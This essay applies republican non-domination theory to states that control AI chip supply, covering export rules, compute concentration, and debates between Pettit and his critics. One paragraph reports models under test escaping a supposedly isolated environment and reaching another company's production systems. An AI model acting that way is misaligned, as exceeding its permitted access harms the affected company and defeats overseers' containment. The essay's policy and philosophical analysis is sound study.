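# Non-domination and the oversight of AI computing power by chip-supplying states

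## Which states control AI chips, and what do republicans mean by domination?

Training the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and nearly all of them come from a supply chain that runs through a few countries. Researchers and officials call the chips' computing power "compute". A supplier state has legal power over an indispensable part of the chain, so it can refuse a sale, attach conditions or stop deliveries. In a buyer state, firms and public bodies depend on chips that a supplier state can withhold. Compute oversight means using control over chips to decide or monitor who builds and uses powerful AI, and how.

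Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party, offers one way to judge that control. Republicans hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, which they call domination, even if the holder of that power is kind and never uses it. The theory was developed to describe the power of masters, kings and husbands, so applying it to chip exports takes some argument. If it does apply, a buyer state might receive every chip it asks for and still be unfree.

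### Why governments can control compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged compute easier to regulate than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can unplug it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time.

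Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. By the paper's 2024 figures, an AI supercomputer could draw dozens of megawatts and fill a building the size of several football fields. Officials can count chips and measure their performance, so they can write numerical rules. They can do this without restricting ordinary computing, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022.

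Control over AI chips can give one country power over another because almost no country can make its own. American firms design most AI processors, chiefly through Nvidia, and make much of the factory equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor (the third, Micron, is American). Japan's role gets less attention, but Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* credits Japanese firms with 84% of one class of deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material on the chip, and with 53% of advanced photomasks,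 the stencils for the circuit patterns.

Political scientists call such positions chokepoints. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes the idea from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off or watch what passes through. The paper is mainly about access to finished AI models, but compute oversight also involves both powers, since a licensing office can refuse a shipment or demand to know how the buyer will use the chips.

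Supplier states also depend on each other, since a country can supply one layer of the supply chain and buy from another. South Korea makes memory for AI chips, but a consortium led by SK Telecom trained its government-backed national model on Nvidia processors.

### How American law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but selling them from there to a third country can still need US government permission under the foreign direct product rule. This rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

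Ordinary US export controls cover goods that leave the country and foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule can also cover an item made abroad with no American parts, if the item is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology or software. The rule has several versions, each of which adds other conditions, such as what the item is, where it is going or who will receive it. An item that meets all the conditions of a version falls under US regulations, and a seller of any nationality needs a BIS licence wherever those regulations require one.

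AI chips easily meet the production test because engineers usually lay out the circuit with American design software and the factory uses American machines. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, US suppliers account for 90% of rapid thermal processing tools, which chipmakers need at several steps. A foundry would struggle to make an advanced chip that the rule doesn't cover. It would also struggle to ignore the rule, because a firm that ships without a licence risks penalties and the loss of the American equipment and software it uses. The United States applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own export-control laws, but this rule gives the United States some control over chips made in factories outside its territory.

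### How concentrated compute is

Stanford HAI put the capacity of the world's AI chips at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and is now used as a unit of computing capacity. Total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Nvidia chips made up over 60% of it. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90%, but that figure covers only data-centre graphics processors and excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

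The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI also found that, in May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters was located in the United States and 15% in China. The common claim that two countries have ninety percent of frontier compute rests on this older count by location.

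Legal control is what matters for a buyer state, and neither ownership nor location measures it. A government can own its chips, keep them on its own soil, and still need a foreign licence for the next batch. Many governments are heading for that position. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing "sovereign AI" projects, publicly funded efforts to build national capacity, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that a national data centre only moves dependence on American technology from the cloud provider to another layer, such as the chips.

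Buyers can't easily go elsewhere. Huawei is the main alternative, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or around 1% through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory. Export controls on lithography machines are part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that the three big memory makers have sold practically everything they can produce. Some buyers do get around the controls on chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. Smugglers can supply a company that is willing to break the law, but a parliament is unlikely to equip a public data centre that way.

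### The safety case for compute oversight

A government without selfish motives could still have safety reasons to oversee AI chips. Sastry and colleagues start with the problems regulators would face if they waited until a model was in use. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, so officials would have trouble finding every copy. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model out of reach of the law. Some harms can also spread far beyond the computer that produced them, as with a design for a new pathogen. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes so much compute that it is difficult to hide. If the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, the best time to act is before or during training, and chips are the most practical thing to monitor.

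They compared this with uranium. Governments track the material and the enrichment plants because both are scarce and because it is too late to act once a weapon is finished. They argued that compute could help in a similar way. Cloud providers could report very large training runs, governments could steer chips towards beneficial projects, and regulators could deny chips to developers who broke safety rules.

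Sastry and colleagues warned that a model could do damage from inside the company that made it, before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, in what it believed was an isolated environment, had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, blame the people who failed to contain the models more than the models themselves. The episode supports oversight during development, but it only weakly supports export licensing, because the developer was American and needed no export licence for its chips. Chip controls also become less effective as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this and argued that the most capable models of the day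 would still need the most compute. If so, chip controls can slow access to the most capable models, but they can't keep any given capability scarce for long.

They warned that compute governance could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes." Companies might capture the regulator, and the wrong people might gain control of a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing controls at least once a year, and writing safeguards into statute where possible. The procedural safeguards they listed include public comment on draft rules, judicial review and inspectors general. But they offered these as domestic measures, which protect people who already have a legislature and courts to turn to. A foreign government waiting for chips is not in that position, and republican theory is most relevant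 to parties like it.

### Freedom as non-interference and as non-domination

On the more familiar view, freedom is the absence of interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty, and held that I am unfree to the degree that other people prevent me from doing what I could otherwise do. If nobody obstructs me, I am free, even if other people have the power to obstruct me.

A kind master could order, punish or sell his slave at any moment but never does, so the slave goes about daily life undisturbed. On the familiar view that freedom is non-interference, it is hard to find anything wrong here while the kindness lasts. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses the case to show what Philip Pettit, Quentin Skinner and other republicans think this view misses. The slave lives as he does only because his master permits it, and he will probably shape his conduct to keep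 the master content, so the master controls him without interfering.

Pettit's definition, as Hamilton reports it, has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, can do so "with impunity and at will", and can do so in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Because the first part concerns capacity, a master dominates even when he is not interfering. Institutions matter to the second part, because a master who had to answer to a court for every order would no longer act with impunity. The third part means that domination can extend to some choices and not others. Freedom as non-domination is secure protection against this kind of power. Pettit compares it to having open doors and no doorkeeper who can shut them more or less without penalty.

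Interference can also occur without domination. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. The friend interferes, but in Pettit's view the lock need not make the drinker less free. A republican can therefore accept a good deal of interference, including laws and licensing rules, if the people subject to it can check it, and object to a power they cannot check even if nobody has yet used it.

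Hamilton applies the theory to people and the algorithms that influence them, and notes that Skinner, Pettit and Cécile Laborde have also argued for protecting states from domination by outsiders. Philosophers including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer oppose the theory and defend the view of freedom as non-interference.

### A data centre by permission

In a hypothetical case, the parliament of a democratic state with no chip industry funds a public data centre to serve hospitals, universities and the weather service. The government orders 4,000 advanced processors, roughly the number in Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud according to CNAS, and needs a licence from a supplier state. Officials in the supplier state wish the buyer well. They read the plans, find nothing dangerous and approve the sale. But their law lets them withdraw the approval whenever they think best, and no outside body can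 make them reconsider.

Suppose the supplier could cut off deliveries but never does. On the non-interference view, it has taken nothing from the buyer, but on the non-domination view, the buyer looks like a slave with a kindly master. The likeness is in structure, not suffering, since a state has an army, a treasury and other trading partners, and the supplier has power only over choices that depend on chips. The example depends on the supplier's good intentions, because if a hostile supplier cut off deliveries, the buyer would lose freedom on both views and the case would not help anyone choose between them.

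The effect of withdrawing a licence depends on the hardware. Under an ordinary licence, installed processors would normally keep running, but undelivered chips, replacements and the next generation would stop coming. Because world capacity more than triples each year, a data centre that cannot buy more chips soon falls behind. Sastry and colleagues also described a stronger mechanism, in which each chip slows down or stops working unless a regulator periodically renews its digital licence. They thought this might be warranted only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high. If the 4,000 processors had this mechanism, the supplier could shut down the data centre as well as prevent its growth.

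## Why might well-meant control of chips count as domination?

The data centre in the example has its 4,000 processors, which the supplier state willingly licensed. To show that the supplier still dominates the buyer, a republican needs several steps of argument, some much easier to defend than others. Most of the material comes from Philip Pettit. *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extended his theory from persons to states, and *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) gave a later version. Both papers concern relations between states in general. Pettit does not discuss chips, so the steps that apply his theory to them could fail even if he is right about everything else.

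1. One party dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice and the other has no control over whether it does.
2. Good intentions on the powerful party's side do not give the other party that control.
3. States can suffer domination as well as people, and when a state represents its people, they suffer it too.
4. A supplier state that can refuse or withdraw chips, or attach conditions to them, can interfere in a buyer state's choices.
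5. The buyer state has no control over how the supplier state uses this power.
6. Therefore the supplier state dominates the buyer state and its citizens, however well it means.

The example assumes that the buyer has no control, since no outside body can make the supplier's officials reconsider. Whether this is true of real licensing depends on what appeal routes exist and on what makes a power arbitrary, which republican theorists disagree about. The other premises need more defence.

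### Control without interference

According to Pettit's 2010 paper, one party controls another's choice to the extent that it makes the choice it wants more likely. Suppose the buyer's parliament is considering a joint research programme with a country that the supplier distrusts. Left to itself, the parliament would have a 60% chance of approving the programme, but the supplier's power over chips lowers that to 20%. The supplier then has a good deal of control over the decision, whichever way the vote goes.

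Some control is harmless. The supplier's ambassador might lower the probability just as far by showing members of parliament good evidence that the partner country steals research. They could check the evidence and ignore it if it was weak, so they would still make up their own minds. Pettit is concerned with what he calls alien control, which does not work by offering reasons that the other side may accept or reject. He divides it into interference, invigilation and inhibition.

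Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, to replace it with a penalised version, or to mislead someone about what the options are. Economic sanctions are one of his examples, because they replace a state's option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and paying an economic cost. The supplier in the example would interfere if it cancelled a second delivery of processors because parliament had approved the research programme. It would also interfere if it threatened to revoke the buyer's licence should parliament approve the programme, even if the threat was a bluff.

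Invigilation involves no visible interference. The supplier's officials read the data centre's reports and approve of the work, but they are ready to withdraw the licence if the work takes a turn they dislike. Parliament then rejects a research programme that the supplier opposes, but for its own reasons, perhaps the expense. The two governments have exchanged no messages, and members of parliament need not know that anyone was watching. Yet if they had approved the programme, the supplier would have stepped in, so it was always likely to get the result it wanted.

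Inhibition requires no action from the supplier. A minister might draft a research programme, then put it away after a colleague points out that the chip licence is up for renewal in the spring. Parliament never votes on the draft, and the supplier never hears of it. For chips, inhibition may be the most important form of control because it leaves so little evidence. The buyer has no refusal to appeal against, the licensing statistics have nothing to record, and the supplier could truthfully report that it had never turned the buyer down.

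Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" for detecting domination between peoples. They are free in relation to one another to the extent that their representatives can speak frankly, without one side having to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". He admits that this is less vivid than his test for individuals, which is whether they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The test is also hard to apply, because diplomats choose their words carefully for many reasons, and a minister who shelves a programme may have had doubts about it anyway.

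The probability definition also has trouble with mistakes. Suppose the minister dropped the research programme out of needless caution, when the supplier would not have minded it. The supplier's power still changed the buyer's policy, but not towards anything the supplier wanted, so it is hard to call this control in Pettit's sense. A republican could reply that the buyer was still exposed to a power it could not check, which is all the first premise requires. That reply relies on the power itself rather than any use of it, and critics doubt that an unused power can take freedom away.

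### The benevolent despot

In a 2010 paper, Pettit considers what he calls the "benevolent-despot solution" to domination between states. One state, strong enough to police the world and benevolent enough to do it fairly, would keep the others from dominating one another. Pettit rejects this solution because, although the weaker states might be safe from each other, they would all depend on the goodwill of the state policing them.

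Pettit makes the same point about government within a country. A kindly colonial administration might give people good laws and protect them from their neighbours, but it would still dominate them, because nothing would oblige it to keep serving them well. He describes freedom as a "modally demanding" good, meaning that it must hold in circumstances other than the actual ones. People are free in a choice only if they would escape interference even if they wanted something different or others turned hostile. In the example, the supplier might elect a new government that cares less about hospitals abroad, or the buyer might decide to work with a partner that the supplier dislikes. The supplier's present goodwill does not protect the buyer in either case.

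Superior knowledge would not stop a supplier state's control from counting as domination either. Its officials may well understand the dangers of AI better than their counterparts elsewhere, and might cite this as a reason to leave decisions to them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the more extreme case of a superintelligent AI system with authority over people. Rost concludes from Pettit's theory that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they are entitled to be the boss. The gap in ability between two governments is far smaller, but neither argument depends on its size.

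The central claim of the republican theory is that a slave is unfree even if his master is reliably kind. The same reasoning applies to a country that buys chips from a settled democracy with a long habit of restraint, even though such a supplier is unlikely to turn on a friendly buyer overnight. Anyone who thinks the slave of a reliably kind master is free, or nearly free, has no reason to accept the second premise. For everyone else, it is probably the safest of the five.

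Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for telling goodwill from real constraint. Citizens sometimes lose out from a public decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes. They can regard this as bad luck if they all share in setting the terms of the process that produced the decision. Otherwise, they have reason to see someone's hostile, indifferent or partial will behind it. Pettit designed the test for citizens and their own government, but it extends naturally to licences. A buyer could call losing a licence tough luck if it had helped to write the rules, but in the example it would have lost the licence because some officials changed their minds.

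The word "benevolent" can mislead. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, warns that scholars who call a powerful state benevolent because others largely consent to its leadership risk playing down how it coerces them, while those who call it coercive risk overlooking how much consent it has. Both warnings apply to chips. Some buyers may welcome a supplier's controls because they fear the same misuse, and their agreement ought to count for something. For Pettit, a constraint that a state endorses for itself, as when it joins a treaty, does not make it unfree in the way an imposed one does. How much a buyer's agreement to a licence counts therefore depends on whether the buyer could have refused.

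### From the state to its citizens

States do not have feelings or lives to lead, and Pettit says he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. When one state is at another's mercy, he is concerned for the people whom the dominated state represents.

He starts from the idea that people are free under their own government if they control it, so that it interferes in their lives only on terms they have imposed. If an outside power can stop that government from adopting certain laws or policies, then to that extent the citizens no longer control it, or at least not alone. When the government acts under the outsider's pressure, it will "channel that external power into their lives". On this account, a people cannot be fully free at home while another state dominates its government.

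In the example, voters chose a parliament that promised to open the data centre to every university in the country. The supplier then makes it a condition of the licence that one university's laboratory stay out. The government complies, and its own officials turn the researchers away. Those researchers can vote against their government at the next election, but replacing it will not help, because its successor will face the same condition. They have no vote in the supplier state. (Where a government does not represent its people in the first place, this step needs a different defence.)

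Other republicans have reached similar conclusions and called for stronger remedies. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that individuals can enjoy non-domination only if all nations become equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weaker ones. Pettit assumes that the world will remain divided into states and looks for an international order that limits what they can do to each other. Both think that a person's freedom depends partly on the way strong states treat weak ones.

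The inference from a dominated state to dominated citizens is plausible, but it is a matter of degree and easy to take too far. Every government adjusts to foreign powers in some way, and if each adjustment made its citizens unfree, no citizens would be free. The supplier state has citizens too, and if they elected a legislature that wants strict limits on chip exports, dropping those limits to please a buyer would weaken their control over their own government. Since both peoples are claiming self-government, republican theorists can settle the conflict only by specifying which choices belong to which people.

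### The seller who refuses to sell

The most natural objection to the whole argument is that a seller who refuses to sell takes nothing away. The buyer has money and no chips both before and after the refusal. It was never entitled to the chips, so it has lost no option that was its own, and the supplier state is no more its master than a shop is the master of a customer whose order it declines.

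Republican theorists have to take seriously how common the power to refuse a sale is. In *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets*, Sagar (2019) argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then the spread of markets puts most people in the world in the position of slaves. He takes this as a reason to doubt the republican account of freedom. Applied to states, the same reasoning would imply that every exporter of copper or wheat dominates its customers. The charge against chip suppliers might then be true, but it would hardly distinguish them from other exporters.

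In the 2010 paper, Pettit distinguishes between two things that a state with something to sell might do. It might make an offer that the other state can refuse, which is not alien control because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones as they were. Or it might exploit the other state's dependence on something essential, which can be alien control even though it may look like an ordinary offer. Suppose the supplier asks for the buyer's vote at the United Nations in return for cheaper processors. If the buyer can manage without them, it can decline and be no worse off, but if it can't, the supplier can demand foreign policy concessions as well as money.

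The comparison with a shop is also wrong about who refuses the sale. In the chip trade, Nvidia and the foundry usually want the business, and the refusal comes from a licensing office in a government that does not own the goods. That looks much more like removing an option than a shopkeeper's refusal does. The reply that a government is entitled to regulate its own companies is a good one for chips that an American firm ships from American soil. It is weaker for chips that a foreign firm makes in Taiwan and sells to a third country, where the American claim rests on the software and machines used in production.

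But the buyer may not have been entitled to the option in the first place. Pettit limits the freedom of peoples to what he calls sovereign liberties, the choices that every people can exercise at the same time without harming others. These exclude economic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation, and one-sided contributions to shared dangers such as climate change or the rise of harmful bacteria. Pettit expects states to work out the full list through long debate and compromise.

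The idea of sovereign liberties sometimes favours the buyer and sometimes the supplier. Every country can run a weather service at once, so doing so is a good candidate for a sovereign liberty. Training a model that could help someone design a pathogen is not a good candidate, so a supplier that prevented only such training would not be invading the buyer's sovereign liberties. Buying as many advanced processors as one wants doesn't qualify either, because memory is sold out and not every country can have all the chips it would like. A buyer could perhaps claim fair treatment in the queue, but not any particular delivery. Republicans can still object to a supplier state deciding by itself which uses are dangerous and who gets chips first.

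### Are advanced chips a necessity?

If Pettit's distinction is right, it matters a great deal whether a buyer state can do without advanced chips. Ó Laoghaire (2020), in *Why Dependence Grounds Duties of Trade Justice*, offers a way to judge this. He is writing about what trading partners owe each other, not domination as such, but he needs the same distinction. On his account, one party depends on another to the extent that the other has a role in its plans for achieving its goals. The dependence is weak if the goal is peripheral or someone else could easily fill the role, and strong if the goal is central and there is no easy substitute, so that leaving the relationship would be very damaging.

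He illustrates this with shops. If the only hardware shop nearby won't serve a man who wants to build a doghouse, it spoils his plan but does him no serious wrong. A grocer may turn away a customer who can buy food down the road. But if someone needs a medicine to survive and only one supplier has it, there is a weighty presumption that the supplier should sell, as long as it can and the burden is not excessive.

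Substitutes for advanced chips are scarce, because Huawei supplies far less compute than Nvidia. A buyer could avoid needing its own chips by renting capacity from a foreign cloud provider or paying for access to finished models, but the leading providers are mostly American, so the buyer would still depend on the supplier state. In *Digital Sovereignty, the Private Sector, and a Social Republican Alternative*, Hoeksema (2024) gives a republican critique of Europe's reliance on large technology companies and recommends digital commons and public media platforms instead. A public body can build a media platform in a few years, but very few states could build a leading-edge chip factory, and those that tried would need foreign machines to equip it.

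The goals are less clearly central. A country with no advanced AI chips can still treat patients and forecast the weather, as every country did until recently. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes dependence on externally controlled technology as a strategic vulnerability that foreign powers can exploit. That is true, but a country can be vulnerable to suddenly losing something it once managed without, if the loss would do enough damage.

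So the answer probably changes over time, partly because of the sale itself. If the supplier refuses the buyer's first order, the buyer is disappointed, but its hospitals carry on as before. Five years after a sale, the hospitals may have reorganised their work around the data centre and given up their old systems. By then the dependence is strong, at least for the hospitals and the weather service (a university research project could more easily wait). By Ó Laoghaire's test, a supplier that refuses at the start does a lesser wrong, if any, than one that agrees and later withdraws.

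Even if a buyer depends heavily on a supplier, the supplier need not sell regardless of the danger. Ó Laoghaire excuses suppliers from duties that would demand too much of them, and helping someone build a weapon is surely too much to demand. But he argues that dependence creates duties about procedure as well as about who gets what, and that it matters, among other things, whether a state can challenge discriminatory treatment. A buyer with no good claim to the chips may therefore still have a good claim to a hearing.

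### Chips that the buyer already has

Control over chips that are already installed is a much clearer case of domination than refusal to sell them. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* examines proposals to build controls into AI chips that would let a third party monitor how much the owner uses them and for what, and shut them down remotely. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government could make such controls a condition of export without anyone else's agreement.

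If the supplier in the example switched off the 4,000 processors, it would be removing an option that the buyer already had, not just declining to sell, because the buyer has paid for them and the weather service is running on them. Someone who defines freedom as non-interference would agree that the buyer had lost some freedom. The scarcity of chips would not justify the shutdown, since the buyer's use of processors it already owns takes none from anybody else.

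Conditions on use are harder to judge, because the buyer agreed to them. If it signed before it depended on the chips, it could have refused the offer, and a fixed rule against, say, work on biological weapons looks like an ordinary contract term. But the proposals that Vipra criticises involve temporary licences that let the provider or a third party decide what the chips are used for and how. A buyer that accepts such a licence does not know what it has agreed to, because it is bound by whatever the supplier later decides. By the time the supplier changes the terms, the hospitals may be unable to manage without the data centre.

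Vipra expects such controls to spread beyond their original purpose, as when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. Other countries would also have trouble trusting the controls, because they could not verify whether the United States was making unmonitored chips or building in hidden access for itself. Monitoring hardware would also make what Pettit calls invigilation much more effective. Under an ordinary licence, the supplier might learn of a policy it dislikes from the newspapers, but with monitoring on the chip it could see the work begin, and the buyer's officials would know that it could.

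Buyers might willingly accept remote controls on their chips. A supplier that can stop a dangerous training run from a distance has less reason to refuse a sale, so the controls could let countries buy chips they would otherwise be denied. But even if nobody used the shut-off switch, the supplier would gain power over any of the buyer's hospitals that depend on the chips.

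## Is freedom lost when a supplier could cut off chips but does not?

Critics of republican theory deny that an unused power to interfere takes away freedom just by existing. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that the loss depends on how likely the power is to be used. Thomas Simpson argues that if unused power did destroy freedom, nobody could ever be free. Niko Kolodny thinks the slave of a kind master has a real complaint, but that it is about ranking below another person. All four write about people and their governments, so their views need some adapting to apply to a chip licence.

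### Freedom in proportion to risk

In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) holds that people are unfree to do something only if others have made it impossible for them, not merely expensive or frightening. Since a robbery victim could always refuse to hand over the money, Carter explains what is wrong with threats by counting combinations of actions. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep the money, and able to walk away, but not to do both. For each combination, Carter takes the probability that someone would prevent it if the person tried. He calls the overall result the person's "expected preclusion", and the higher it is, the less free the person is.

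He argues that probability must count, because it would be absurd to call two people equally free when others are 99% likely to stop one of them and 1% likely to stop the other. Kramer defends a similar view. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) uses this view to explain why a slave who avoids punishment by flattering his master is still less free than someone with no master. The slave's freedom depends on how likely others would be to interfere if he tried to do something, whether or not he tries. He cannot both stop flattering and avoid punishment, so he has fewer options, even if nobody ever touches him.

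The view extends fairly easily to licences. Carter notes that people who can't afford a plane ticket are unfree to board, because someone would very probably stop them. A buyer without a licence is likewise unfree to import the chips, because the manufacturer or a customs officer would stop the shipment. This is true whether or not the supplier state is entitled to refuse, because Carter treats how much freedom someone has as a question of fact and considers justification afterwards.

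### A 1% risk and a 30% risk

Suppose the buyer's parliament plans to run its data centre for ten years and needs chip deliveries throughout. One supplier has a 1% chance each year of cutting off deliveries, and another has a 30% chance. For simplicity, the risk stays the same every year, and any cut-off comes at the start of a year and is permanent.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Chance of ten years without one | Chance of a cut-off within ten years | Average years of supply, out of ten |
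|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 9.5 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 97.2% | 2.3 |

(The second column is 0.99 or 0.7 raised to the tenth power.) Even the small risk adds up to nearly one chance in ten over the life of the investment. But the two buyers are in very different positions, and any finance minister would want to know which one applied. A theory that only classifies both buyers as dominated leaves out this difference.

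Now suppose that both figures apply to the same supplier: the yearly risk of a cutoff is 1% if the buyer stays out of a joint research programme that the supplier dislikes, and 30% if it joins. A cautious parliament never joins, so its deliveries will probably arrive on time for a decade. But the buyer would have only a 2.8% chance of both joining the programme and keeping its chips for ten years, so on Carter's view it has lost freedom even though the supplier has done nothing. Carter's view therefore accounts for much of what Pettit calls inhibition without appealing to power as such.

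On the probabilistic view, buyers under the same rule can also lose different amounts of freedom. Carter and Shnayderman compare how the US Patriot Act affects two men, Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The Act gives the government the same powers over both, but the government is much more likely to use them on Musa, so Musa loses more freedom. An export rule could similarly give a supplier the same legal power over a close ally and a non-aligned state, but reduce the non-aligned state's freedom far more.

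Carter disagrees with Pettit, who counts bluffs as interference. Carter holds that a buyer that gives in to an empty threat acts unfreely because it acts out of fear, but is still as free to act as it was before the threat. He thinks such cases matter little in politics, since a government that never carries out its threats will not keep its power for long.

### The same risk for different reasons

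Republicans also take probability into account. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) write that protecting someone always means making it less likely that a powerful party will interfere, however much it might want to. But while Carter measures the overall chance of interference, republicans measure the chance of interference if the powerful party turned hostile.

Two suppliers could each pose a 1% yearly risk of cutting off their buyer, but for different reasons. A friendly supplier would want to do so in only one year out of a hundred, but nothing would stop it. A restrained supplier would want to do so in one year out of ten, but an independent tribunal would block nine out of ten attempts. Because the risk is the same, Carter should judge the two buyers equally free, other things being equal. A republican would say that only the restrained supplier's buyer has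 any protection, and that the other has just been lucky in its supplier.

If relations worsen and each supplier wants a cut-off in three years out of ten, the yearly risk of a cut-off rises to 30% with the friendly supplier but only 3% with the restrained one. The chance of ten uninterrupted years falls to 2.8% for the friendly supplier's buyer and 74% for the restrained supplier's buyer. Republicans can cite this difference as the reason for wanting institutions instead of goodwill.

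Carter can fairly reply that if relations might sour, a proper estimate of the risk should have included that from the start, so the friendly supplier's figure was never really 1%. Carter and Shnayderman make a similar point about the kindly master. For his slave to be almost as free as other people, the master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did, and very unlikely to sell the slave or die without arranging for his release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". Similarly, the risk of a supplier state cutting off chips would have to stay at 1% whatever the buyer did and whoever won the supplier's next few elections. Few pairs of countries could be confident of that, and any estimate should take past reversals of US policy into account.

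The dispute therefore comes down to a supplier whose goodwill is secure for the whole ten years. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, accepts that people will worry more as interference becomes more likely. But he says they have a second reason for concern, which is that someone has power over them, however unlikely interference is. Liberals reply that people in no real danger, whatever they did, would have no cause for fear and so no reason to call themselves unfree. Neither side has an argument about this case that should persuade the other, and the case hardly ever arises for an investment in chips.

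If Carter and Kramer are right, supplier states would need to make cut-offs less likely, but principle would not require them to give buyers a say. They could sign long contracts, let buyers stockpile spare processors, or get both main parties to support the same export rules. A tribunal would be worth having only if it made cut-offs less likely. Kramer, whom Carter and Shnayderman quote, adds that the best way to make the use of oppressive power unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating it. If so, his view and the republican one will often recommend the same policy.

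### Could anyone be free in the republican sense?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that republicans set a standard nobody can meet. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere together, but none alone. In his first case, one master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse to help. The slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two, since either could change her mind. In the second case, all three are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill keeps them from combining, and republicans have always said that goodwill isn't enough for freedom. It would still be sensible for the slave to stay on good terms with them.

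Everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit man drawing water from a village well, whose neighbours have all sincerely given up caste. They could still change their minds and attack him together, so by republican standards they dominate him. By the same standards, presidents and generals are dominated too, and so would everyone be in a society of saints.

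Pettit has a particular difficulty because he relies on the people's collective power to keep their government in check. Simpson argues that if the people can act together to restrain a state, they can also crush any individual, and that if they can't, the state dominates everyone. Giving each person an equal say doesn't help, since a man whose gang turns on him is no safer for having had an equal influence over it.

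Simpson's argument applies to states with little change. Enough states acting together could ruin any one of them, including a chip supplier. A group of states strong enough to make a supplier reconsider its licensing decisions might also be strong enough to turn against the buyer it was protecting. If Simpson is right, calling chip suppliers dominating would not distinguish them from any other group of powerful states, and no treaty could fully free a buyer from domination. He concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue, their willingness to hold back when they could do harm. A supplier state's good character would then count towards the buyer's freedom, contrary to the argument for domination.

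### When a coalition really has power

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group of people who could act together, but have not yet combined, is only a potential team and does not dominate anyone. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together. But even if two of them wanted to attack her, neither would know about the other, and they would have no agreed time or place. Asking a stranger to join in would be risky, because in a healthy society the stranger would probably be appalled.

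A group becomes a capable team when its members know that they would support each other and how they would do it. Lovett and Pettit's example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. When a black customer walks in, each white customer knows that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the others will help enforce the demand. The white customers dominate the newcomer even if none of them makes that demand.

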